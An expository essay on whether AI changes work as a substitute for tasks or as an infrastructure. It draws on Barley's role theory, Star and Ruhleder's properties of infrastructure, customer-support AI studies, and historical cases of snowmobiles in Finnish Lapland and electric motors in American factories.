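# AI as infrastructure rather than substitute: how algorithmic systems change work and ways of life

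## What it means to call a technology a substitute or an infrastructure

Research on artificial intelligence (AI) and work covers what happens to jobs, organisations and daily habits as people use software for things that used to need a person. Two descriptions of AI recur in this research. In the first, AI is a substitute that takes over a task from a person or an older tool, while the way the surrounding work is organised stays much the same. In the second, AI is, or is becoming, an infrastructure, meaning a technical base that many activities depend on and that people take for granted, so that changing it also changes those activities. Electricity is the usual example.

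Most public debate about AI and jobs concerns substitution. Stephen Barley, an organisational sociologist at the University of California, Santa Barbara (UCSB), starts from the technical base instead. His book *Work and Technological Change* (2020) draws on more than three decades of research into how technology shapes work and employment, according to UCSB's publication notice.

### One reply to one customer

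Suppose a company gives the workers who answer complaints by text chat a program that reads each incoming message and drafts a reply. Viewed as a substitute, the program does writing that the workers used to do, so each worker can handle more customers, or the company can employ fewer workers. A researcher would count how many issues the workers settle per hour before and after the change.

In *Generative AI at Work*, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2024) studied 5,172 support workers at a large firm that sells business software, as the firm introduced a generative AI tool in stages. They found that access to the tool raised the number of issues resolved per hour by 15% on average.

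The same data also fit a description that focuses less on the count and more on how the work changed. Workers could edit or ignore the software's drafts and stayed responsible for every conversation, including replies they had not written themselves. Less skilled workers seem to have begun writing more like the skilled ones. When outages cut off the suggestions, workers still did better than they had before the tool arrived, which suggests that they had learned from the software some of what novices otherwise learn from colleagues. Customers also became less likely to ask for a supervisor.

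Ni, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI in Action*, looked more closely at the customers' side. On its shopping platform Taobao, the Chinese company Alibaba gave about half of 5,940 support workers, chosen at random, an assistant that suggested a diagnosis and a solution early in the chat. Those workers' customers wrote shorter messages, uploaded fewer pictures and sent more brief affirmative replies, and the conversations still differed in later stages, when the assistant was no longer involved. Economists call such an effect on people who did not receive the technology themselves a spillover. The trial lasted four weeks and included only workers in their first year, so it can show little beyond changes in the conversations themselves. It would take years to find out whether customers come to expect quick, complete answers from every company and think worse of companies that can't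 provide them.

*The Landscape of Generative AI in Information Systems* (2026), a synthesis of earlier reviews, lists as an open question who is liable when work that AI generated and a person reviewed fails. A company that thinks only about hours saved has little reason to ask this until something goes wrong.

### Tasks, roles and kinds of software

A task is a single unit of work, such as answering one complaint about a late parcel. A job is a bundle of tasks. A role is what a person in a position does and how others expect that person to deal with people in other positions. A support worker's role includes knowing when to fetch a supervisor and how much to promise a customer, things that rarely appear on a list of tasks. A machine can take one task out of a job without anyone else noticing, but a change in a role always involves at least two people.

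An algorithmic system is software that ranks, predicts, decides or generates, together with its data and the people who run it. Taobao's support service has several, including one that matches customers to workers, partly on the workers' past performance. That system is older than the drafting assistant, which is a form of generative AI, meaning models that produce text, code, images or other content on request.

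An agent is an AI system that carries out a multi-step task by itself, using tools such as a browser or a code editor. (Call centres also use "agent" for their human staff, who are called workers here.) Designers often combine several agents. *ShopEase* (2026), a prototype for customer support, includes two agents whose titles used to describe something people did for one another. An "Escalation Agent" handles the cases that need a person and can pass them on for human review, while a "Supervisor Agent" coordinates the workflow and controls what information goes where.

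### The case for each description

The substitution view is popular for good reason. Orlikowski's *Duality of Technology* quotes a 1976 definition of technology as "the substitution of equipment for human labor". Economists now have a much more careful version, the task model, which *Tasks at Work* (Acemoglu, Kong and Restrepo, 2024) reviews. In this model, each industry has to complete a range of tasks, and each task goes to the type of skilled worker or machine with the comparative advantage in it. The model also allows for technology that makes workers more productive at the tasks they keep.

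Treating a technology as a substitute has the advantage of producing testable predictions. If machines take over the writing of replies, then, other things equal, demand for people whose main skill is writing replies should fall, and so should their pay or their numbers. Hiring and wage records can show whether that happened. The approach also matches what employers often say they want from software, the same output from fewer paid hours. Ni and colleagues measure the length of chats partly because shorter ones may mean lower labour costs. Taobao's customers meet a chatbot before they can reach a person, and for the conversations that the chatbot finishes alone, it is accurate to say that a machine now does the work.

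Treating a technology as a substitute wrongly assumes that everything around the task stays the same. Kling (1993), in *Behind the Terminal*, used the term "direct substitution" for the belief that replacing a device with a more powerful one brings the same gain to everyone in every setting, and tested it on an imaginary university department. The secretaries use Apple computers, which work well with the department's laser printers, while the professors use IBM machines and older dot-matrix printers. If two more laser printers replace two of the dot-matrix printers, the equipment list looks better, but some professors lose the printers they could use and the secretaries gain two. Comparing the printers alone would not reveal this transfer from one group to the other. Kling adds that computerisation often brings new divisions of labour, and that people may come to expect themselves and their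 colleagues to work differently and faster.

The National Research Council's *The Changing Nature of Work* (1999), from a committee that Barley co-chaired, distinguishes incremental change, which builds on the existing technical base, from change in the base itself. Incremental changes can throw an office into confusion, as a new operating system might, or even destroy whole occupational communities. But they leave the wider pattern of occupations alone, and broad shifts in that pattern "usually require a change in the technical infrastructure". The committee put digitisation, the conversion of words, numbers and physical events into binary signals, on a par with electrification. Whether a change is infrastructural can't be judged by how disruptive it is, since substitution can lead to severe layoffs and a change in the base may at first put nobody out of work.

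If software is infrastructure, it should affect tasks that it does not perform. The same software should have different results in different organisations, because their roles and equipment differ. The largest effects should come late, after training, contracts and habits have adjusted, and by then going back should be expensive.

Software companies already talk about agents in similar terms. *From Code-Centric to Intent-Centric Software Engineering* (2026) describes software development with agents as "not merely a better autocomplete system", because it connects AI models to code repositories, security scanners, deployment systems and monitoring. In *Developing a Roadmap to an AI-first Organization* (2026), a case study of embedded software development (programming devices such as controllers), participants expected agents to write the implementation and engineers to spend more of their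 time validating it, coordinating with others and keeping up their knowledge of the domain. One participant said that autonomous agents "cannot just come into one of our teams" unless the organisation changes too. This is decent evidence of how engineers see their situation, but weaker evidence of what will happen to them, because people seldom describe their own jobs as replaceable.

The term "infrastructure" can also be applied too widely, because almost any outcome can pass for a "reorganisation of work" if the description is loose enough. Joyce (2023), in *New social relations of digital technology and the future of work*, warns against overstating how new a technological system is when wider employment practices remain unchanged. A fair test is to look at the support desk some years on. If it has the same career ladder, the same supervisors doing the same things and the same sort of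 customers, but fewer workers, then substitution explains what happened and calling the technology infrastructure adds nothing.

A technology can be both a substitute and an infrastructure, even within one workplace. Taobao's chatbot takes over whole conversations, while its drafting assistant changes how workers and customers handle the rest. Which description explains more can depend on the period considered. "The machine drafts the reply" may cover nearly everything that changes in a month but miss the most important change over ten years. Brynjolfsson and colleagues describe their results as medium-run effects within a single firm, and they could not observe wages or overall demand for labour. They think firms might respond by hiring more novices, or might look for systems that replace labour altogether. They also found that the best workers increasingly followed the software's suggestions,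 although this made their conversations slightly worse. Since the software learns from what these workers write, later versions may have less to learn from. Measuring issues resolved per hour would not reveal that problem until it was well advanced.

### When something is an infrastructure

A useful account of what makes something infrastructure came from studying a failure. In *Steps Toward an Ecology of Infrastructure*, Star and Ruhleder (1996) followed the Worm Community System, software meant to link some 1,400 biologists who studied a tiny nematode worm. They visited 25 laboratories and interviewed and observed more than 100 biologists. Most of those they spoke to liked the system, but most had not signed on. Many had trouble getting it to run where they worked, and many turned to the new World Wide Web instead. The same software became working infrastructure for only a few biologists.

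Star and Ruhleder concluded that one should ask *when* something is an infrastructure, and for whom. The water supply is a settled part of making dinner for a cook, but something to fix for a plumber. The internet does not support a blind person's communication if there is no Braille terminal. Star and Ruhleder list eight properties of infrastructure, which the table illustrates with electricity and email.

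| Property | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Embeddedness | It sits inside other structures, social arrangements and technologies | Wiring runs inside walls, and architects, insurers and appliance makers all assume it |
| Transparency | It supports a task without anyone having to set it up afresh | People switch on a lamp without thinking about generators |
| Reach or scope | It extends beyond one event or one site | An email crosses companies and countries, and people can search for it years later |
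| Learned as part of membership | Insiders take it for granted, and newcomers have to learn it | A new employee finds out whom to copy into an email and how fast to answer |
| Links with conventions of practice | It shapes a community's habits, and those habits shape it | Day and night work affects electricity rates, and the rates affect when people work |
| Embodiment of standards | It connects to other tools in a standard way | Any lamp with the right plug works in any socket, and rival email programs exchange messages |
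| Built on an installed base | It grows out of what already exists and inherits its limits | Email kept the office memo's "cc" line, short for carbon copy |
| Visible upon breakdown | People notice it when it fails | A blackout shows a household how many of its habits need current |

Several of these properties describe people as much as equipment. For example, an email program's design doesn't determine how soon a reply is due, but an employee who misjudges this will soon be corrected. The installed base explains why old arrangements survive inside new ones. Computers kept the typewriter's QWERTY keyboard, and optical fibres run along old railway lines. Breakdown is the most useful of the eight properties for researchers because it lets them find out what people depend on without asking them to guess.

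Star and Ruhleder also thought that loose talk of infrastructure could do harm. If everyone speaks as though a system simply supports "users", one powerful group's way of working can become the standard for people it does not suit. The same caution applies to AI, and whether AI systems have the properties of infrastructure should be checked in particular workplaces.

### The other "AI infrastructure"

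In news reports, "AI infrastructure" usually means data centres, chips and the power stations that feed them. *Governing Artificial Intelligence as a Macro Socio-Technical Regime* (2026) uses the term in roughly this way, citing Star and Ruhleder in support, for the material and organisational base that turns investment into working AI capacity: computing power, energy, data and technical platforms. Whoever controls this base gains market power and makes others dependent, so infrastructure in this sense also has social consequences.

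Still, the two senses refer to different things. A newly opened data centre is AI infrastructure in the news sense even if no office relies on it yet. A program that drafts replies could become infrastructure in Star and Ruhleder's sense at a company that owns no chips, once new workers learn the job through it and nobody remembers how to staff the desk without it. Spending on data centres is therefore weak evidence about whether anyone's work has changed.

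Hardware is one layer of infrastructure. *Towards Creating Infrastructures for Values and Ethics Work* (Wong, 2025) describes the internet as cables and data centres, but also as global standards, the bodies that negotiate them, and laws about who may use which connection. Access still varies widely, partly because companies decided that some regions were not worth connecting.

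## Barley's theory of how technologies change work

Barley's account of technological change covers two scales. The first is whole economies, where a new technical base slowly replaces an old one over many decades. Here Barley relies on the history of technology and on William Faunce, a sociologist who wrote about factory automation in the 1960s. The second is a single workplace in the months after a device arrives, when people find out what they now have to do and whom they now have to ask. Barley developed a theory of roles for this scale from field research in hospitals.

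### Change in the technical base

The 1999 National Research Council committee thought that technological change usually affects occupations in three ways. It creates some occupations and shrinks or ends others, it raises the skill that some jobs need and lowers it in others, and it changes the mix of skills in ways that aren't simply an increase or a decrease. An incremental change can do all of this. If a bank replaces programs written in COBOL, an old business programming language, it may no longer need its COBOL programmers, but it still runs on computers and employs programmers.

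Substitution is usually incremental in the committee's sense, but many incremental changes, such as a new feature in a program people already use, replace nothing.

The committee's example of a change in the base is the second industrial revolution, which began in the late nineteenth century. Its technologies included electrical power, interchangeable parts, the internal combustion engine, the telephone, the typewriter and the vertical filing system. Until then, production had depended largely on hand tools and on muscle, wind and water, with some help from steam engines and railways. The new technologies "slowly made obsolete" the occupations tied to the older base. No single technology did this. In an office without telephones or filing cabinets, a typewriter is just a quicker way to write letters. It therefore makes sense to look for infrastructural change in groups of technologies that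 come to depend on one another, and "Is the chatbot infrastructural?" is probably too narrow a question.

Digitisation is one such group. In 1999, the committee placed it at the core of developments that already included artificial intelligence, along with microelectronics, robotics, telecommunications and the internet. This makes it harder to call AI infrastructural today, because AI runs on existing computers, data and networks and so could count as an incremental change to the digital base, however many jobs it alters. But programmers used to write the rules that software followed, whereas an AI model gets most of its behaviour from examples. That difference may be big enough to create a new base, or AI may be a late stage of the digitisation the committee described. When the committee wrote, historians were still debating whether digital technology amounted to a third industrial revolution.

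In *The New World of Work* (1996), a pamphlet for the British-North American Committee, Barley had sketched what a broad occupational shift might look like. McRae (1996) summarised it for newspaper readers in *You can't treat a skill-force like a workforce*. The factory system had arranged people vertically, in a chain of command. Barley expected firms to become more horizontal, with specialists pooling skills their managers lack, until firms resembled "confederacies of occupations". People would then build careers more by gaining a reputation in their field, often across several employers, than by climbing within one company.

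Employment figures partly supported this. Demand for professional and technical staff was rising sharply in Britain, and forecasters expected the same in the United States, while manual and craft work declined. Managerial jobs were also growing, though more slowly, so the figures were better evidence for the rise of specialists than for the decline of hierarchy. Still, a count of lost jobs would miss the outcome the pamphlet describes, because the relations between occupations change along with the number of people in them.

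### Faunce's four components

Barley (2020), in *Work and technological change*, places AI in a much longer history of automation. Faunce had argued that every production system has four components, and that the history of technology is their progressive automation. UCSB lists them in Barley's terms as energy, transformation, transfer and control. Shepard's doctoral thesis, *Man-Machine Relationships, Attitudes Toward Work and Meanings in the Work Role* (1968), which Faunce supervised, defines them under slightly different names. Energy is the source of power. Transformation is the work tools do to turn raw material into a product. Transfer moves material from one operation to the next, and control regulates the quality and quantity of the output.

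A workshop that makes wooden chairs might start with a joiner who makes each chair by hand, supplying the power, shaping the wood, carrying the parts across the room and judging whether the legs are even. Then the owner buys a steam engine, and later electric motors. That much power makes it worthwhile to install lathes and mechanical saws, each built for one kind of cut, and to hire operators who make the same part all day. Parts soon pile up faster than people can carry them, so the owner adds conveyors, which also set the pace of work. Finally, sensors measure each leg, a computer adjusts the lathe when its cuts drift, and a few people watch the screens.

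Faunce held that each component has to reach a certain level before the others can develop further. A conveyor, for example, would be of little use between two joiners with handsaws. This sequence is common but has exceptions. Oil refineries, chemical plants and power stations had advanced transfer and control almost from the beginning. Some industries may never get beyond mechanised tools, and different parts of a single factory can be at different stages.

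Work does not change in a steady direction along the way. Shepard compared craftsmen and assembly-line workers in the car industry with the people who monitored equipment in oil refineries. Feelings of powerlessness and meaninglessness were lower among the craftsmen, higher on the assembly line and lower again among the monitors, and this held when Shepard took account of age, education or income. Mechanised tools had split work into fragments, while automatic control gave some workers responsibility for a larger share of the process. (The monitors worked in a different industry from the other two groups, so something about refineries other than their technology may explain part of the difference.)

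Shepard also used the four components to explain why studies of "automation" contradicted each other. Researchers found that workers in a semi-automatic steel tube plant and a semi-automatic car factory did not feel they had gained responsibility. Other researchers found that workers in industries with more advanced transfer and control did feel this. The researchers had used "automation" to describe different levels of technology. Studies of "AI" at work could easily disagree for the same reason, since the term covers both a spam filter and an agent that writes software.

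In the chair factory, AI is mostly used for control. A camera with an AI model might reject cracked seats, and a forecasting program might set the number of chairs to make next week. This continues a development that the management scholar James Bright described in 1958, when he ranked machines on seventeen levels, from hand tools that respond to a worker's actions up to machines that correct their own performance and anticipate what they need to do. A program that adjusts a lathe before its cuts go wrong belongs near the top of Bright's scale.

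Generative AI can perform transformation and transfer as well as control. At a support desk, the raw material is a customer's message and the product is an answer. A program that drafts the answer performs transformation, the system that matches customers to workers handles transfer, and a rule about when a person must step in is a form of control. An agent that reads a complaint, writes a reply, passes on a refund request and checks that the money arrived does all three. Offices also seem to have automated in a different order from factories, since email was moving messages between desks decades before software could write them well.

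Leonardi and Barley (2008), in *Materiality and change*, offer some support for this wider reading. They point out that much research on information technology studies tools that send or store information and neglects tools that transform one kind of information into another. Their examples include medical imaging, maps that combine many sources of data, and engineering simulations.

It may be hard to judge whether AI is a break with the past or one more step while the change is still happening. In the 1950s Bright thought of automation as an extension of earlier mechanisation, while the consultant John Diebold thought it a revolution. Yet Shepard noticed that the two described the most advanced systems in much the same way. Shepard held that "yesterday's revolutionary is today's evolution", though a technology that develops gradually can still have revolutionary effects.

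### From a device to an organisation

Faunce's components help sort technologies, but they don't explain how a machine affects people who never touch it. Barley proposed a mechanism in *The alignment of technology and structure through roles and networks* (1990). The mechanism builds on the anthropologist Siegfried Nadel's view of social structure as a pattern of relations between roles.

Barley divides a role into a nonrelational part, which is what a person does without reference to anyone else, such as operating a machine or reading its output, and a relational part, which is how that person deals with other people. A new device first affects the nonrelational part, by changing tasks and the skills they need. If the tasks change enough, people begin to deal with each other differently. They may ask a different colleague for help, or start giving advice to someone who used to instruct them.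 When enough of these dealings have changed, so has the organisation's network, the pattern of who talks to whom and who depends on whom. A machine can't alter that network directly, so the network changes only if each earlier change is large enough to cause the next.

Leonardi and Barley describe a case in which the full sequence of changes occurred. Until the early 1980s, two occupations dealt with crash safety at car companies. Design engineers worked out the vehicle's structure, and technicians crashed real cars into obstacles to see how well it held up. Simulation software came into common use in the late 1980s. It combined drawings of the car with figures for speed, the elasticity of steel and many other conditions. Within several hours, it produced a three-dimensional picture of the crash and data on how energy moved through the car's body from moment to moment.

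Neither the design engineers nor the technicians had the knowledge to do this work. By the mid-1990s a new occupation, the performance engineer, had emerged to do it. Performance engineers were at first go-betweens for the designers and the technicians. As the software improved, they could reliably predict crash test results, so companies had less need to destroy expensive cars. Performance engineers became central to the development of new vehicles, while design engineers lost status and power.

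During the same period, car makers also adopted online communication tools, large databases and shared document stores, which let them divide crash work into modules and spread it around the world. These tools changed how engineers worked, the first step in the chain, but people in the new locations took on the same roles, with the same relations and balance of power. The comparison is a good one because the industry, period and kind of work were the same and only the tools differed. It is still just one case, and an engineer whose work had gone abroad might not agree that the communication tools did not change the structure.

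All the steps in Barley's theory occurred when the Dutch police introduced an algorithm to help predict crimes. *Assessing employment and labour issues implicated by using AI* (Willems, Hotan and colleagues, 2025) summarises research on this case by Waardenburg, Huysman and Sergeeva. The algorithm's predictions were opaque, so somebody had to work out what they meant. This new task became the job of "knowledge brokers", who interpreted the data and formed a new relationship with police management by discussing it with them. The brokers eventually gained power because their interpretations guided what officers did in the field. A researcher who only asked which police tasks the algorithm had taken over would not have noticed the brokers.

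Many AI tools probably stop at the first step. Suppose the same police force bought software that turned officers' dictated notes into typed reports. Officers would spend less time typing but would still send the reports to the same people, who would use them as before. If the saved time led the force to employ fewer officers, that would be plain substitution.

AI may also change the order of the steps. The devices in Barley's 1990 study were medical imaging machines, which someone operates before discussing the results with anyone else. A chatbot, by contrast, interacts with people directly. The drafting assistant at Taobao changed how customers wrote, and in *ShopEase* one program supervises others. In cases like these, a program takes over part of a relationship from the start, and there may be no earlier change in tasks to observe. Barley's sequence would then need revising, although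 technology might still affect an organisation only through what people do and whom they deal with.

### Role systems and technology stacks

In a chapter of the 2020 book, Barley and Matthew Beane extend the theory to what they call intelligent technologies, which include AI, robots and self-driving vehicles. Their concept of a role system covers the tasks, roles, relationships and networks of everyone a technology affects. They also use the concept of a technology stack, which consists of the layers of other technologies that a technology needs to work.

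The concept of a role system helps researchers avoid treating a job as a bundle of independent tasks. Willems and colleagues use the example of skin cancer. AI may be able to diagnose the disease, but a doctor still has to decide which facts matter for this patient and how to talk about them. If AI takes over the diagnosis, this also affects people other than the doctor. A trainee may have learned to recognise the disease by making diagnoses that a senior colleague then corrected. A nurse may have known from the doctor's manner which patients to see first. A researcher who only compares the software's accuracy with a dermatologist's would miss all of this. Beane's research on robotic surgery also found that training is easy to overlook.

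The technology stack shows how far a change might spread. Crime prediction software depends on crime records, the officers who enter them and the forms they fill in, as well as on databases, networks, computers and electricity. People work on every layer, so a tool that removes work at the top may create some further down, perhaps at another company or in another country. Weak layers can also limit what the tool does. Better prediction software won't help much if officers record some kinds of crime carelessly.

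The stack also gives "infrastructure" a fairly practical meaning. A technology at the top of a single stack can change the work of the people who use it. If the same technology is a lower layer in thousands of stacks, a change to it reaches people who may not know that it exists. An AI model can occupy both positions. One company's employees might use it as a chat program, while another company's accountants aren't told that their software depends on it. When the supplier alters the model, the accounting software changes as well.

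Neither concept has an obvious limit. The stack behind a chatbot includes chips, power lines and even copper mines, and its role system could include the customers' families. Researchers have to choose where to stop, and that choice will affect what they find. Someone who looks only at the company that buys the software will see fewer new jobs, and perhaps more lost ones, than someone who also looks at its suppliers.

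### Is this technological determinism?

In his 1990 article, Barley argues that a technology's material features have an "immediate impact" on roles and that the effects then travel upwards "in an orderly manner". This can sound like technological determinism, the view that technology causes social change whatever people want or do. If the theory were deterministic, there would be little point in asking how an organisation should introduce AI, because the software would produce the same effects however it was introduced.

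Leonardi and Barley reply that critics have confused two separate questions. The first is whether people could have acted otherwise. Determinists say no, and voluntarists say yes. The second is whether what people do is caused mainly by physical things, including technology, as materialists think, or by ideas, norms and beliefs, as idealists think. Barley had set out the four resulting positions in 1998, and the table gives an example of each.

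| | Materialism | Idealism |
|---|---|---|
| **Determinism** | Early research on information systems, which explained changes in organisations as effects of the technology | Harry Braverman's argument that managers' ideology made the loss of workers' skills inevitable |
| **Voluntarism** | Ergonomics, which holds that tools shape behaviour but that people can redesign or refuse them | Studies that trace a technology's effects to the beliefs and aims of its users |

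Leonardi and Barley want to combine materialism with voluntarism. Their best example is ultrasound. During an examination, the person holding the probe has to decide what to do next from what is on the screen. Radiologists therefore had good reason to let sonographers, the technologists who carry out the scans, learn to interpret the images and act on their own judgement. This radically changed relations between the two occupations. Radiologists could have refused, but they would then have had to do every scan themselves. Twenty years later, sonographers in almost all hospitals still had more diagnostic knowledge and independence than most other technologists. The machine had made this arrangement much easier than the alternative, and hospitals had chosen it.

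People also continue to make choices about a technology after it has arrived. Leonardi and Barley recount Orlikowski's two-year study of a system for tracking technical problems. Its designers built it to make specialists work in the way they thought best. They succeeded only partly, and as the specialists' habits changed, the specialists asked for modifications to the software. Willems and colleagues describe a sales organisation where managers and technologists disagreed about what was worth knowing and who should decide. The organisation ended up using the technologists' algorithm, largely because the sales managers made a tactical mistake and lost standing. If the managers had been cleverer, the same algorithm might have gone unused.

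Statistics can overstate technology's effect on work. The National Research Council committee discussed a 1986 survey of more than 6,000 people in six British cities. Of those who used automated or computerised equipment, 67% said that their work had become more skilled over five years, compared with 39% of those who did not. Duncan Gallie, who analysed the answers, thought that the difference probably reflected workers' bargaining power and managers' ideas about motivating staff more than the equipment itself. Americans who used a computer at work earned 10 to 15% more than otherwise similar people, and economists found about the same in Germany. But the German data also showed higher pay for people who used pencils and paper. Since the ability to use a pencil is not rare, computers may also have gone to people who would have earned more anyway. The committee added that neither Gallie nor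 the economists had evidence for a specific alternative explanation.

The reply to the charge of determinism works well for the role theory but is less convincing for the long history. Leonardi and Barley complain that older theorists used "technology" to mean a whole production system, including its people and processes, and then jumped to law-like claims about it. Faunce's four components also describe a whole production system, and a history in which factories automate one after another leaves little room for anyone's decisions. The refineries that did not follow the sequence show that it isn't a law. Barley's emphasis on choice would be stronger if he explained who made the choices at each stage.

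People do not all have the same choices, and an organisation may choose a technology that most of the people in it did not. Radiologists could consider whether to share the reading of scans, but the design engineers who lost status to performance engineers had probably not agreed to it. In *Technology, Power, and the Social Organization of Work* (1988), Barley argued that a full account of technological change has to include a technology's capacity to alter the balance of power at work, as well as its physical form.

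### Can the theory predict anything?

A theory that allows the same machine to have different results in different places is difficult to refute. It can explain a change in roles as the result of a chain of effects that the device started, and a lack of change as a chain that stopped early. Barley's early work raised this problem, since it found that identical CT scanners led to different structures in two hospitals. By 2008 Leonardi and Barley thought researchers had shown often enough that the same technology can have different results, and they proposed asking instead why different organisations so often get similar results from it.

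They suggest two reasons why organisations reorganise in similar ways. The first is that organisations copy each other. They send people to see how earlier buyers use an expensive system, and they hire consultants and trainers who teach the same methods everywhere. The second is that the technology may make other arrangements too difficult or costly, as ultrasound did. If companies reorganise around AI in similar ways because they hired the same consultants, different advice would lead to different results, but better advice won't change much if the software makes every other arrangement expensive.

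Leonardi and Barley also hypothesise that technologies that produce new forms of information change the organisation of work more than those that help people do existing tasks more efficiently. Researchers could test this by predicting a technology's effects in advance. The crash simulations fit the hypothesis but can't test it, because it came partly from that case. The Dutch police case is better evidence, because predictions of crimes gave managers a new kind of information and a new role followed. If the hypothesis is right, a program that only types up reports should have much smaller effects.

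However, a large enough gain in efficiency can look like something new. Leonardi and Barley concede that a large team of engineers with unlimited time and money could, in principle, have calculated much of the crash data by hand, but it would have taken years, so nobody did it. Similarly, a company could always have paid supervisors to read every conversation at its support desk, but in practice they would have read a small sample. If software reads all of them, a supervisor knows things about each worker that no supervisor knew before, even though the task is an old one. Much of generative AI likewise makes familiar work so cheap that people may start to do it where they would never have paid for it before.

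Leonardi and Barley admit that a technology's decisive features are hard to identify before people use it. But some signs appear early. Around 1990, an observer could have seen that crash simulation software needed knowledge that no existing occupation had. Observers can also check whether other technologies have begun to depend on the new one, and whether people who don't use it now need its output to do their jobs. No one could have predicted from these signs that design engineers would lose power, but the signs would have justified watching an engineering office with crash simulation more closely than an office with a new email program.

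For the economy as a whole, the argument can become circular. If researchers call a change infrastructural because occupations shifted, they cannot then use those shifts as evidence that occupations shift after infrastructural change. The committee avoided this problem by defining digitisation technically, as conversion into binary signals, which an engineer can recognise without employment data. AI needs a comparable definition before anyone can properly test whether it is a new base.

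Leonardi and Barley's hypothesis is easier to falsify. Before a group of companies introduces AI, researchers could record which tools will give people information they never had and which will only speed up existing work. Five years later, companies with the first kind of tool should have more new occupations and more changes in who depends on whom. The hypothesis is wrong if tools that only speed up work, such as programs that draft emails, have reorganised just as many offices.

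## What earlier technologies show

People have not used AI models for long enough to show whether Barley is right that a change in the technical base alters occupations and habits over decades. Historians can follow an older technology from its first buyers to a time when hardly anyone remembers working without it, and can compare places that adopted it with places that didn't. But wages, roads and laws changed during the same years, and wars broke out, so it is hard to tell how much of the change in work and habits the technology caused.

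### The snowmobile in Finnish Lapland

Barley's example of a substitute that changed a way of life comes from the anthropologist Pertti Pelto, who studied the Skolt Sámi of northern Finland (Barley uses an older name, Skolt Lapps). According to Cultural Survival, the Soviet Union seized the Skolts' homelands after the Second World War, and they eventually settled in the Finnish village of Sevettijärvi. Pelto did fieldwork there in 1958–59, before anyone had a snowmobile, and again in 1967, when herders across the region were using them.

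A snowmobile looks like a simple substitute for a reindeer sled, since both carry a person across snow. According to Helander-Renvall's *Logical Adaptation to Modern Technology*, a schoolteacher bought the first one in Finland in late 1961 for fishing trips and hauling wood. The following winter, a few Sámi herders in Kaldoaivi, a district in the parish of Utsjoki, tried snowmobiles in their work. The northern districts had 60 snowmobiles by 1963/64 and 335 a couple of years later.

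Müller-Wille and Pelto (1971), in *Technological change and its impact in Arctic regions*, give the fullest figures, mostly for Utsjoki. Herders there abandoned the reindeer sled completely within four years. The last man to travel by sled, in the winter of 1966/67, was 70 years old, and he eventually bought a snowmobile too. The herders sold their draft reindeer to other parts of Lapland, where people raced them.

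Before snowmobiles, herders with sleds and skis stayed out with the animals for weeks at a time and managed one or two main roundups a season. With snowmobiles, eight to ten drivers set out from different points, searched a district of about 2,000 square kilometres for scattered groups of reindeer, drove them to an agreed spot and went home for the night. After some days they had a herd of 1,000 to 1,500, which they drove to the corral. In the 1968/69 season, herders used about 40 snowmobiles in six main roundups, gathered 5,110 reindeer in all and sold about a third of them.

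The old methods survived in some places. Snowmobiles frightened the reindeer at the mouth of the corral, so people on foot or on skis finished driving them in. Kaldoaivi's herders stopped using dogs at this stage and later went back to them. The Skolts, who worked among conifers and steep hills, kept using a mix of snowmobiles, skiers and dogs.

A snowmobile cost about $1,000 to $1,400 in 1969. The wealthier herders bought first, and Müller-Wille and Pelto write that their advantage forced the others either to take on a severe financial burden or to give up herding. A bank in Utsjoki lent money to those without cash. Owners then had to keep paying for fuel and repairs, and Pelto called this kind of dependence on outside supplies "de-localisation". According to Helander-Renvall, herders needed bigger herds to pay for the machines, but they also slaughtered more animals, which gradually depleted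 some of their herds.

Pelto thought that the cost of machinery was dividing a formerly egalitarian community into richer and poorer herders. Most Sámi families in the area had made part of their living from herding, but it was becoming the occupation of a smaller group of professionals. On the positive side, herders spent more time at home, and Sámi from different areas met more often, which Müller-Wille and Pelto connected with a stronger sense of common identity.

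The snowmobile best fits the description of infrastructure in its effect on people who did not want one. Once most herders had snowmobiles, those who still preferred skis found it harder and harder to take part in herding at all.

Snowmobiles may still explain less of the change than is often assumed. Utsjoki had gained a road to Norway in 1957. Refrigerated trucks and mobile slaughterhouses opened distant markets during the 1960s, and reindeer meat became a delicacy in southern cities. In *Mobile Phone Revolution in the Tundra?*, Stammler (2009) argues that explaining the changes by mechanised transport alone overstates its effect, and compares them with what happened on the Russian tundra. The Soviet Union introduced its own snowmobile there in the mid to late 1970s, modelled on a Canadian one, but it had no comparable effect on the nomads. Distances were long, fuel and spare parts were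 hard to get, sleds remained convenient for controlling the herd, and Soviet planners preferred aeroplanes and helicopters.

Stammler calls this evidence rather anecdotal because it was a by-product of other fieldwork. It still suggests that the Finnish outcome depended on petrol, repair shops, bank loans and buyers for the meat as well as on the snowmobile. In *The Steel Dog in the Canadian Arctic*, Hoshang similarly treats the snowmobile as a "technological complex" of machines, fuel, tools, skills and knowledge, close to what Barley and Beane call a technology stack.

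### The electric motor in the factory

Snowmobiles changed herding within a few years, but electric motors took about four decades to change American factories. In 1990 the economic historian Paul David used the history of electric motors to explain why computers had done so little for productivity. Devine (1983) had already described the engineering in detail in *From Shafts to Wires*.

In a nineteenth-century factory, one large steam engine or water wheel usually turned long iron or steel shafts that hung from the ceiling, and leather belts carried the motion down to the machines. All the shafts turned all day, even if only a few machines were in use. The machines had to stand in rows beneath the shafts, even if that didn't suit the order of the work, and one broken shaft could stop a whole room.

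Manufacturers first used electric motors to drive machinery in about 1883. Early buyers replaced the steam engine with a motor and kept the shafts and belts. At a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, a single motor drove 1,200 looms this way. In Faunce's terms, only the source of energy had changed. Manufacturers then began to divide their machines into groups, each with its own motor and a short shaft ("group drive"). Finally, they gave each machine its own motor ("unit drive") and took the shafts down. The table combines Devine's figures with one for 1919 from David and Wright's *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (1999).

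| Year | Electric motors' share of capacity for driving machinery in US manufacturing | Common use of motors at about that time |
|---|---|---|
| 1899 | Under 5% | Turning the old shafts, with group drive in some newer plants |
| 1909 | 25% | Group drive |
| 1919 | Just over 50% | Group drive, with unit drive spreading |
| 1929 | About 78% | Unit drive in new plants |

The obvious benefit of motors, cheaper power, was small. Group drive typically saved 20 to 25% of the coal, but fuel or bought electricity made up only about 0.5 to 3% of the cost of a product. Even at the top of both ranges, the saving came to less than 1% of total cost. In 1901 an engineering professor, F. B. Crocker, summarised manufacturers' reports that output often rose by 20 or 30% with the same floor space, machinery and number of workers. These were the manufacturers' own estimates, and companies that sold motors had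 an interest in repeating them, but the reported gains in output are too much larger than the savings on power to dismiss.

The extra output came from the layout. Without shafts overhead, managers could arrange machines in the order of the work, so workers carried materials shorter distances. Travelling cranes could reach any part of the floor. Roofs no longer had to support the shafting, and a fault in one machine didn't stop the others.

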